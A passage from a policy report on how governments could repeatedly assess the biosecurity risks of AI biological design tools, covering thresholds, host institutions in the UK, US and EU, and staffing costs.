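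That observation was out of date almost immediately. On 16 April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, with a plugin that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. It limited access to approved partners. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released general-purpose models with meaningful gains on biological tests. Teran added a postscript to cover all three, in effect an early review triggered by events.

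The scans help identify what to watch, but they can't show how much risk has changed, because the experts do not score the same tools on a fixed scale and some of the experts change between editions. The two sets of interviews were also only a few months apart, so it is unsurprising that the second group reported incremental progress.

Their forecasts could still help a government set its schedule. The experts in the spring edition thought the most important development of the next two to five years would probably be systems that design molecules, test them and retrain on the results in a continuous automated cycle. Teran warned that these could produce rapid gains that are hard to foresee or reverse. If such systems arrived, the 18-month median would no longer be a good guide and a six-month interval could be too long.

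### If-then thresholds

Under an if-then threshold, a government decides in advance what it will do if a stated capability appears. The National Academies' committee recommended that the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, develop an if-then strategy. It wanted them to track data as well as models, because a model needs suitable training data and the data may therefore give earlier warning.

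The committee described a sequence in which officials begin monitoring for a capability once researchers assemble a dataset that might support it, then watch for dangerous outputs if the capability appears. For example, if researchers established clear links between the genetic sequences of viruses and the severity of the diseases they cause, the government would test whether AI models could use those links to make predictions or designs.

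All four of the committee's examples lead to more testing, assessment or monitoring. A government could use them to decide when to begin an early review, but not what to do if the review confirmed the danger. Participants in the workshop behind RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* wanted measurable triggers that would allow timely mitigation even where nobody can calculate the full risk. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report from December, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) link specific capabilities of biological tools to policy responses, including steps to take before a capability arrives. They found no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to particular advances in this way.

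Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, gave an example from outside AI in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026). In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately, since an emerging pandemic would require billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi's team had already agreed on sustained transmission between people as the sign to look for. The team checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unexpected rise in cases, and advised against a briefing.

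Panjabi wants similar rules for AI. One trigger he proposes is proof that AI has substantially reduced the practical laboratory skill people need to do dangerous work in biology. The response would be to expand screening at DNA suppliers, for benchtop machines that make DNA, and at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

To apply this rule, officials would have to define "substantially" and decide what counts as proof. A randomised trial would be the best evidence, but one the size of the February 2026 trial of novices would usually miss a modest improvement. Officials who waited for a statistically significant result might therefore act late. They could use two thresholds, with a suggestive result triggering a larger trial and a clear result triggering expanded screening. The rule should also specify who decides that a threshold has been crossed and the date by which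 the response must begin.

Panjabi's other two examples are less complete. One trigger is evidence that a person without advanced training has used AI to solve experimental problems that once required an expert, which he pairs with independent testing of models before release. The other is an order for a worrying AI-generated sequence, which he pairs with watermarks and tracing. These measures would mostly help officials detect the event, so they would have to be in place before it happens. Officials would still need to agree on what to do next.

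Without agreed definitions of thresholds, experts can disagree about whether one has been crossed. In August 2026, Axios reported that a RAND report's lead author thought the most dangerous thresholds still lay ahead. By October, Bill Gates was warning that AI had crossed thresholds that year, including one for biological attack. Both may be right, since they may have meant different thresholds. Panjabi agreed with Gates that a line had been crossed, but noted that no action followed because nobody had decided beforehand what it should be.

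Thresholds can also miss gradual change. Each tool in a series could fall just short of the threshold, or an agent and a tool could together do something that neither can do alone. Similarly, Teran said that single advances in the spring scan looked incremental but their combined direction was significant. Governments therefore have good reason to keep the scheduled rounds, in which assessors look at the whole field, even if they have a long list of triggers.

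A government might also redefine a threshold when the agreed response becomes inconvenient. Publishing the rule in advance would make that harder to do quietly. The public version could describe the capability in general terms and leave out the details of the test, which might be sensitive.

### Keeping the rounds comparable

A recurring assessment has to change its method as the field changes. AI agents were a minor consideration in 2024, and an assessment that ignored them now would miss much of the risk. But if the method changes between rounds, a rise in the number of red tools may reflect the new method rather than a change in the tools.

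Assessors can separate the effect of a new method from real change in the tools by applying the new method to the old tools. Suppose they rate 13 of 57 tools red in one round (23%) and, using a revised method, 20 of 60 in the next (33%). If 17 of the original 57 come out red when rescored with the revised method (30%), about two-thirds of the apparent rise is due to the change in method. Assessors should rescore using the evidence from the first round, since a tool that has since become easier to obtain might get a higher score for that reason.

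Rescoring all the old tools would take a lot of expert time. Rescoring a random sample of perhaps 15 would take about a quarter of the work but give a less precise answer.

The choice of tools can also hide a trend. If assessors always score the most advanced tools and rate them against one another, the share in the red band could stay at a quarter while the tools become much more dangerous. Each score therefore needs a fixed description of what a tool at that level can do. When tools reach the top of the scale, assessors can add a higher level without changing the others.

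Inviting the same experts back, as NTI does, makes it less likely that a difference in scores between rounds comes from a change of panel, but a stable panel may keep its blind spots. The best compromise is probably to keep some members, replace others, and compare the two groups' scores. If the newcomers consistently rate the same tools higher, the change of panel explains part of any rise in scores.

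A short summary of changes since the last round would help readers who see only the headline numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes one, covering developments since the January 2025 edition. An assessment of biological tools could also list, at least in a restricted version, each changed rating and the reason for it: new evidence about the tool, wider availability, a more capable agent or a revised method.

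### When alerts outrun the response

Faster monitoring helps only if someone can deal with the results. In the triage example, experts would confirm six or seven new red tools a year. A team that needed six weeks to test each tool could test eight or nine a year. That would cover the new ones, plus only about two each year of the 13 that the Index had already rated red, so clearing the backlog would take five or six years. A second testing team could clear it in just over a year, whereas doubling the speed of the search would not shorten the time at all.

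Legislation is slower still. Panjabi noted in October 2026 that a bipartisan Senate bill on DNA screening had not moved since January. A monthly alert that the risk had grown would not have made the bill more useful to officials who had no power to act on it.

If alerts are frequent and most lead to no action, ministers may also learn to ignore them, including the few that matter. Teran reported a related complaint from several experts that the field has focused on producing evaluation results without first settling how much risk is acceptable, so the results cannot guide policy.

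A monitoring team could therefore send an urgent alert only when it can name an available response and the official responsible for it, and hold other findings for the next scheduled round. Under this rule, a serious danger for which nobody had prepared a response would not trigger an alert. The team would need a separate route for those cases, through which it would ask ministers to decide on a response by a set date.

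## Which state body should run the assessment, and with what powers

An alert is useful only if some official has the duty and the power to act on it. The main advantage of a government assessment is that it can meet this condition, which a think tank's cannot. A law or executive order assigns the assessment to a particular body, and public money pays for it. The assessors can obtain information that developers have not published, and a named decision-maker has to receive the result. The Global Risk Index could not require developers to answer questions, and no minister had to read it.

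The mandate for a recurring assessment has to outlast the administration that issued it. The US executive order that set a reporting threshold for biological models was issued on 30 October 2023, and a new president rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An assessment repeated every six months under that order would have run only twice. A statute is harder to cancel but takes much longer to pass.

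A duty to receive the result is also weak if the recipient can file it without responding. A stronger duty would require a written reply by a set date, even if the reply only explains why no action is needed.

### What the assessor needs the power to find out

Much of what an assessor wants to know about a biological tool is already public. The main gaps are results that developers left out of their papers, tools that companies keep in-house, and plans for release. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so a few weeks' notice of a release may be more useful than a broad power to demand documents afterwards.

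Governments have so far got early access to general-purpose models mostly by agreement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the testing public or cover every leading company. Negotiating similar terms with hundreds of university groups would be far harder.

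Laws aimed at large developers miss the same groups. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill in the US House of Representatives that applied only to frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million. A revenue threshold spares start-ups a burden and still covers the companies that build the largest language models, but it would also exempt nearly every academic laboratory.

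Research funding is a better way to reach these groups. A funder could require groups that take its grants to notify the assessor before releasing the weights of a tool in a listed category. The US government already uses funding this way for synthetic DNA, under a policy of November 2026. The requirement would not apply to a company that takes no grants.

National powers also apply only within a country's borders. Epoch AI attributes most biological models to the United States and China, so even with the strongest powers, a British assessor could compel only a small share of developers. It would depend on published papers and foreign counterparts for information about the rest. An American assessor would gain much more from the same powers.

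### Keeping the rating apart from the decision

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book. Critics were accusing regulators of bending the science on cancer-causing chemicals to suit decisions they had already made. The committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates the harm, from risk management, which weighs that estimate against costs, law and politics to decide what to do. It broke assessment into four steps: identify the hazard, work out how the response varies with the dose, estimate people's exposure, and describe the overall risk.

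The committee wanted agencies to keep risk assessment distinct from risk management and to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate. It did not want to move assessment into a separate institution, because it thought assessors and managers needed to talk to each other.

The distinction is useful for biological tools. If the same officials rate a tool and decide whether to restrict it, they may mark it amber to avoid a fight with a university, or red to justify a rule they already want, and nobody reading the rating could tell that this had happened. If the rating is put in writing before the decision is made, a minister who decides not to act on a red rating has to take responsibility for that choice.

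The best objection is that no rating is free of policy. When two experts disagree about a tool, someone has to decide whether to base its colour rating on their average or on the more worried expert's score, and that is a choice about how cautious to be. Setting the threshold for a red rating is the same kind of choice. The Red Book itself acknowledged that assessors fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions that science alone cannot settle, and the evidence on biological tools has more gaps than most.

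The objection is stronger for deliberate misuse than it was for chemicals, because an attacker, unlike a chemical, may change behaviour when a regulator acts. The risk from a tool also depends on defences that are themselves management decisions. The same tool would be less dangerous if every DNA supplier screened its orders well, so an assessor has to assume how well suppliers screen before rating it.

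*Science and Decisions* (2009), by a later National Research Council committee, addressed part of this problem by recommending that decision-makers help plan an assessment at the start, so that it compares the options they have.

The objection is right that assessors cannot keep policy out of their method, but that is no reason to let ministers change a rating they dislike. Before each round, ministers could decide and publish how cautious the scale should be and which responses the assessors should compare. After that, they would have no say over the rating of any particular tool.

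### Five possible hosts

A government could assign the assessment to an AI institute, a health or biosecurity agency, a defence laboratory, a central cabinet office or a body led by intelligence officials. The ratings below are broad judgements about each type of body, and particular agencies will differ.

| Host | Technical skill | Access to secrets | Reach over academic developers | Main conflict of interest |
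|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI institute | Strong on testing models, thinner on pathogens | Through partner agencies | Mostly persuasion | Needs the goodwill of AI companies |
| Health or biosecurity agency | Strong on disease, thinner on AI | Some | Good where it funds or regulates research | May fund or use the tools it rates |
| Defence laboratory | Strong on biological weapons | Good | Weak | May want the tools for its own work |
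| Cabinet office | Little of its own | Good | Through other departments | Works closely with ministers |
| Intelligence-led body | Mostly borrowed | Best | Weakest | Would judge the weight of its own evidence |

AI institutes are the usual choice. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended that CAISI lead tests of the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. CAISI and AISI already have secure systems for testing models and staff who know how a test can mislead. But they have mostly tested chatbots and agents, which a tester can question in English. A model that takes in and produces protein sequences needs different tests, and usually a biologist to interpret the results.

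Their parent departments also have other aims. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) lists AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as leading on responsible innovation and sharing the job of building a thriving life-sciences sector. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. Both arrangements are good reasons to let the institute publish ratings without a minister's approval, though neither proves that anyone would soften a rating.

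A health agency knows how diseases spread and which countermeasures exist, which an AI institute could not easily learn, so it would be better placed to notice when a new vaccine had made a capability less worrying. In the United States, the health department also funds much of the relevant research through the National Institutes of Health. This would give it leverage over developers, but also an interest in not finding fault with its own grantees. During an outbreak, the agency would probably stop the assessment before any of its other work.

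Defence laboratories have scientists with security clearances who understand how biological weapons work, and some have facilities to handle dangerous pathogens. This makes them the natural place for tests that an AI institute could not run safely. However, they are poorly suited to represent the assessment publicly, because academic developers may be reluctant to share unpublished work with a military laboratory. Other governments might also suspect that a programme that tests whether tools can produce dangerous designs is weapons research, even though the Biological Weapons Convention permits protective work.

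A cabinet office can call on every other department, which matters because responsibility for biology is scattered. The British strategy divides its 15 outcomes and three supporting aims among ten departments, agencies and units. But a cabinet office would have to commission the technical work, and its officials mainly help ministers make decisions. It is therefore better suited to receiving the ratings than to producing them.

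Intelligence agencies already test AI for cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for the classified benchmarks that President Trump ordered in June 2026, an assignment that the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called a significant institutional choice. The NSA is a plausible tester of hacking ability because it employs many people who do that work. No US intelligence agency has a similar standing in biology. An agency used to classified work would also find it hard to explain a rating to a university group, and the group would find it hard to contest the rating.

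No single body does well on all four criteria, so it is probably best to split the work. An AI institute could run the assessments and keep the method stable, with biologists on loan from the health agency and the defence laboratory. Intelligence agencies could supply evidence about who might misuse a tool, but would not control its capability score. The cabinet office would receive the ratings and get a decision on them. This would also separate risk assessment from risk management without creating a new institution.

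### The United Kingdom

Britain has most of the parts of such an arrangement but has not combined them for this purpose. It set up AISI in 2023 to monitor risks from advanced AI but, unlike the EU, did not regulate how companies develop the most advanced models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that the government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not yet done it when the paper was written. AISI therefore relies on companies agreeing to give it access to unreleased models. The paper proposes a regulator for the most advanced AI development and, separately, defensive measures against risks from biological design tools.

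By July 2025 the UK government had set up a permanent way to test whether advanced AI could help people misuse chemistry or biology. AISI's published biological results mainly cover general-purpose models, including whether they can write a usable laboratory protocol or help someone fix a failed experiment. AISI repeats these tests as new models arrive, but this does not oblige it to survey specialised tools, many of which come from groups that have no agreement with it.

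The Cabinet Office has a biosecurity unit and a Biothreats Radar, which combines open-source intelligence and official assessments in near real time. The radar's first version, released within government in May 2025, tracked threats such as disease outbreaks. The government also produces an "all source" threat assessment covering chemical, biological and radiological security. Ratings of biological tools could feed into both the radar and this assessment, where officials across government would see them alongside other biological threats.

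DSIT's Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel is the nearest thing to a recurring discussion of the subject. Its members, from industry, academia and think tanks, meet every quarter. Their priorities include horizon scanning and the convergence of engineering biology with AI. The panel advises on policy but does not score individual tools.

The newest body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, has no stated task of rating biological tools. The government announced it on 24 October 2026 as an independent non-profit organisation that will work with the UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, among others. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives it the broad mission of helping the country understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. It will first work on earlier detection and on faster development of vaccines, treatments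 and other countermeasures.

The Lab could take on that task later, since "understand" is part of its mission, but its reliance on AI companies would be a problem. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing power and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the Lab's resources. Basecamp Research, which builds biological AI models, will give the Lab access to them, and Google DeepMind may do the same with its specialised science models. These partners are useful for developing vaccines, but if the Lab also rated tools, it would have to judge its own suppliers and might lose access to a model by giving it a bad rating.

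### The United States

The United States has more measures in place, but nearly all of them concern cyberattacks, general-purpose models or the supply of DNA.

CAISI's remit is the closest fit. Its interagency taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, known as TRAINS, lets it draw on expertise from defence, energy and health agencies. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged CAISI and other agencies to evaluate models for biological risks. CSIS recommended that CAISI apply these resources to biological design tools as they evolve, which would make the testing recurrent, but no law requires CAISI to do this.

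Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review in which companies can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. A classified benchmark determines which models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, and biology plays no part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The order is not to be read as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Bond and Shivaram, 2026, for NPR). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not check what it covers.

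In practice the government has gone further than the order. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such informal pressure can work on a few large companies that need good relations with the government. It would be much less effective against hundreds of research groups, most of them unknown to officials.

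In late September the White House announced another executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented them as showing a preference for working with the industry over regulating it. President Trump then named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, none of whose four leaders runs a health agency. The other three come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the task force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

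The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. The period ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risk. One of the study's three subjects is biosecurity and dual-use applications. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

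Science advisers write the study and the task force decides what to do, which fits the Red Book's distinction quite well. The chair's position fits it less well, because Clayton oversees the agencies that would supply the secret evidence and also leads the task force that would act on it. The study might cover biological tools, but there is no announced plan to repeat it.

The task force has begun to set requirements for companies. By early December it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This requirement also targets the handful of companies at the frontier of general-purpose AI.

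The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, released on 5 November 2026, applies to academic biology because it requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers, which check the customer and the sequence. NIST must write the standards and tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily" on developers of biological design tools. The policy reduces the danger from these tools in general, because a user still has to turn a design into physical DNA, but it does not require anyone to find out which tools are dangerous.

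A separate White House policy from July 2026 restricts high-risk life-sciences research. It covers plans to create or modify certain dangerous agents when the idea came from computer modelling. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including model development, unless an entity of concern is involved, such as one from a country of concern.

Congress has several proposals but has passed no broad law on AI in biology. The three main ones, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing regime and power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare how they would work:

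- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would also use independent verifiers, and would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into effect.

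The July text of the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers help with biological weapons only if it comes from a frontier model, so it misses biological tools. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original version, said it focused on the largest developers and most advanced models. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version (Hashim et al.). A new under secretary would make the rules, receive incident reports and license the outside verifiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The under secretary's office could in principle also host an assessment of biological tools if Congress widened the definition of catastrophic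 risk.

The Congressional Research Service cites S. 4363, a Senate bill, as an example of how Congress could direct the next biodefence threat assessment to examine the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the government's powers. This proposal is the closest in subject to a review of biological tools, but it concerns only the next assessment, not a recurring series. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

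### The European Union

The EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess biological risks repeatedly and reduce them, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains. This duty continues after release. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers, who do the assessments themselves.

Most biological tools probably fall outside this duty. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about ten times the largest run reported in Epoch AI's biological database. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a general-purpose model would normally have used more than 10²³ operations in training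 and be able to generate language, images or video. A tool that produces only protein sequences would not normally qualify. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

Whether the largest biological models count as general-purpose is arguable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats some of them that way. The Commission could try to take the same view, and it can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if the model falls below the compute threshold. Without such a decision, the provider of a specialised tool could have no duties under these provisions, even if the tool were more dangerous than a chatbot.

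European experience also shows the risk of leaving assessment to developers. GovAI found that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their biological evaluations are hard to compare. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a specified response for each capability threshold. A state assessor that applied one method to every tool would avoid this problem.

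None of these measures requires a state body to assess biological tools in repeated rounds:

| Measure | Repeated assessment of general-purpose models? | Repeated assessment of biological tools? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Yes in practice, by agreement with companies | No stated duty |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | No | No |
| CAISI and TRAINS (US) | By agreement with companies | Recommended but not required |
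| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Voluntary, for cyber capabilities | No |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | One study so far, plus external auditors | Biosecurity is part of the one study |
| Synthesis-screening policy (US) | No | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI (US proposals) | Yes, in different forms | Only for a tool that met the bill's definition of a covered model |
| S. 4363 (US bill) | No | One assessment of engineering biology |
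| EU AI Act | Yes, by the provider | Only for a tool that counts as general-purpose |

### From a red rating to a decision

A hypothetical case shows why the choice of host body matters. A university group publishes a paper about a new biological tool and plans to release the weights in eight weeks. The assessors read the paper and rate the tool red. Somebody then has to confirm the finding with a test, talk to the group, set out the options and get a decision. The government might ask the group to limit access to vetted users, have the group's funder insist on that, or let the release go ahead and tighten DNA screening. If the test takes six weeks, two weeks remain for the other steps.

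An AI institute could start the test quickly, though it might first have to build one for this category of tool. It would have trouble persuading the group to wait, because the university has signed no agreement with the institute and a journal is expecting the weights. The institute's parent department may also hesitate to press a leading laboratory in an industry it is trying to promote. The release would then go ahead despite a sound and well-documented finding.

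A health agency would probably understand the biology sooner and might know the researchers. It is more likely to have trouble testing the model, because few of its staff can run an unfamiliar one, and those who can may be working on an outbreak. If it funded the researchers, it could demand a delay, but its only evidence would be a paper.

A defence laboratory might run the test smoothly, but the result might then become classified. Officials would have to ask the group to change its plans without telling it what they had found. A researcher who hears only that the government is worried cannot fix the tool, for instance by removing some of the training data, and may reasonably suspect that the government is overreacting.

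A cabinet office could bring all the departments together within days, but they might not agree. The science department would want to protect research, the interior ministry would want to stop the release, and the health department might want the tool for vaccine work. Each is responsible for part of the problem, and unless one minister has the authority to decide, the eight weeks could run out while officials redraft the options.

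An intelligence-led body that reports to the president could get a decision fastest, but it might never ask for one. Its staff would look for a group that wanted to use the tool, find none because the tool is new, and give the tool lower priority than a cyberattack already under way. If the body did act, its existing means of influence, such as an accord signed by chief executives and a reporting system for AI companies, would not cover a university.

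Whichever body hosts the assessment, a tool's release goes ahead if the government does nothing. A funder could change that with a standard grant condition requiring researchers to withhold a tool's weights for up to 60 days while the government decides, if the assessor rates the tool red before release. If the government has not replied by then, the researchers would be free to publish. Officials would have a reason to decide in time, and researchers would know the maximum wait.

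The condition would cover only tools whose developers took the funder's money and gave notice, so a group abroad could still release something similar in the meantime. It would also delay some useful work. If only six or seven new tools a year were rated red worldwide, as in the earlier triage example, any one country's funders would rarely have to apply the condition.

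## Staff, expertise and cost

Giving officials 60 days to respond to a red rating is useful only if someone can rate the tool in time. One round of assessment takes fewer working hours than its scale suggests. But it requires people with very different training, some of whom need a security clearance, so finding the staff is likely to be harder than paying them.

### Who does what

| Role | Contribution |
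|---|---|
| Computational biologists | Judge from a paper what a tool can do and how it compares with others in its category |
| Laboratory virologists and microbiologists | Judge whether a tool's output would work in practice and how much skill that would take |
| Machine-learning engineers | Run the search software, check benchmark claims, and judge how easily users could adapt a model or strip its safeguards |
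| Risk analysts | Run expert elicitation, keep the scale stable between rounds and report disagreements |
| Security-cleared intelligence analysts | Put the assessors' questions to the agencies and compare the tools with what is known about possible attackers |
| Editors | Decide what goes into the public and restricted versions |

The team needs laboratory scientists, although they are the easiest staff to leave out because most of the work is reading papers about software. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' account of a roundtable with more than 50 experts, shows why. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and seldom write it down. Participants warned against assuming that impressive output from a model leads to real-world capability, and also against assuming that today's bottlenecks will last. A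 team of only modellers would be prone to the first error.

Some participants also wanted to publish findings for accountability and send sensitive details through protected channels. The editor has to separate the two, which takes some knowledge of biology because two sentences that are harmless in separate chapters may reveal sensitive information when read together.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for staff trained in both AI and biodefence. Until there are enough of them, an assessor can pair a modeller with a laboratory scientist on each tool.

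### Eight categories and too few specialists

The Global Risk Index's eight categories range from protein design to automated experiments. Someone who can judge protein-design models may know little about viral vectors or how to validate a model of the immune system. If every category needs one computational and one laboratory reviewer, covering all eight takes up to 16 specialists.

A government could hardly offer every specialist a permanent job, because each would have too little work. The Index scored 57 tools, or about seven per category. If each reviewer spends 12 hours on a tool, a specialist has about 86 hours of work in a round, or just over two weeks. The government therefore needs a small core team and a panel of outside experts whom it pays by the day.

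Such a panel might be about the size of the workshop that RAND held with NTI in Paris in 2025, where about 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions answered questionnaires and then took part in three sessions. This format suits broad questions, such as where to set a threshold. Scoring individual tools would take each member longer, because they would have to read the papers first.

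The Commission on Biodefense wants the government to arrange access to experts before a crisis. A standing panel would do this, and the core team could also ask it for an early review. But the field is small, so the people best able to judge a tool may have built it or a competing one. Members would have to declare their interests and stay out of decisions on their own group's tools.

A government can also use a test developed by an outside organisation. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company Scale that is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. CAISSI, formerly CAISI, is the US testing centre. A partnership like this can supply a missing test quickly, but the agency still needs its own chemist to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

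### An illustrative labour estimate

The numbers of tools below come from the Index. The times are assumptions.

| Stage | Tools | Hours per tool | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 1,131 | 0.25 | 283 |
| Review of the shortlist | 367 | 2 | 734 |
| Full scoring by two reviewers | 57 | 24 | 1,368 |
| All stages | | | 2,385 |

If a full-time employee works about 1,600 hours a year, one round takes one and a half staff-years. This estimate depends most on the time for full scoring, since each extra hour per reviewer per tool adds 114 hours to the round. If reviewers needed 40 hours per tool instead of 12, the round would take three and a half staff-years.

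The estimate covers only reading and scoring. Suppose searching for tools takes 200 hours, expert elicitation 600, intelligence work 800, and management and editing another 800. The elicitation figure assumes two days from each of 25 people, plus 200 hours of staff time for preparation and analysis. These additions would double the total to about 4,800 hours, or three staff. Testing any of the tools would cost extra.

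Published pay figures give a rough estimate of staff costs. Most offers for the technical jobs AISI advertises fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension. At the midpoint of £105,000, an employee costs up to about £135,000 a year including pension, before employer taxes, computing and office space.

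| Schedule | Hours, reading and scoring only | Hours, all work | Staff, all work | Pay and pensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full round a year | 2,400 | 4,800 | 3 | £0.4 million |
| Four full rounds a year | 9,500 | 19,100 | 12 | £1.6 million |

Four rounds a year would probably cost somewhat less than four times as much as one, because an intelligence analyst who already follows the subject doesn't have to start from scratch each quarter. But much of the effort would go into rescoring tools that had not changed.

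Partial updates take much less staff time than a full round. At the recent rate of about 60 new models a month, a six-monthly update would start with about 360 tools. If a third of them made the shortlist, as in the Index, and 12 went to full scoring, the update would take about 610 hours of reading and scoring. Two updates a year would need about half as many hours as a single full round.

### What AI triage can save

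Language-model screening, such as RAND plans for its Risk Index Observatory, would replace only the early stages of the work, the first look and the shortlist review. In the estimate above, that would save at most 1,017 hours, or 43% of the time spent on reading and scoring.

In a more realistic case, software does the first look, staff check one tool in ten, and the shortlist review takes half as long. This saves about 620 hours a round. An engineer who spent half the year maintaining the software would use 800 hours, so a government that assessed the tools once a year would lose time overall. With four full rounds a year, it would save about 2,500 hours, far more than the maintenance takes. Automation is therefore mainly a way to assess more often or cover more tools. RAND lists at least seven people on the Observatory's team, compared with the Index's six authors.

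Software can already do much of the clerical work, such as recording how developers released a tool, detecting when a restricted tool becomes public and drafting a summary of the paper. Experts still have to decide whether a minor result matters for misuse, whether a laboratory step is feasible, and what to do when two reviewers disagree. The team also has to be careful about where the software runs, because the reasons for a red rating may be sensitive and staff should not paste them into a commercial chatbot.

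### Budgets and recruitment at AISI and CAISI

In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). CAISI has far less. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. That money is part of the $55 million for NIST's AI work cited in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies that AISI has roughly $80 million a year. The think tank IFP gives CAISI's operating budget as $15 million.

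Twelve staff paid at AISI's rates would cost about $2 million a year. That is less than 3% of AISI's budget but a fifth of CAISI's $10 million budget.

CAISI may get more funding under a bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, NIST (2026) planned to spend $17 million more on AI, partly to expand CAISI.

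Current staff numbers are harder to establish than budgets. An undated description on UK AISI's website mentions "over 30 technical staff", which is probably well below the present number. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that NIST, CAISI's parent, had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office, and that its information technology laboratory had lost about 89 people and had 289 left.

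Pay is an obstacle to staffing in both the US and Britain. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* notes that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for nearly all US government workers. In Britain, AISI's technical allowance narrows the gap. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures also frustrate staff, and that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. AISI has piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep interviews and oversight.

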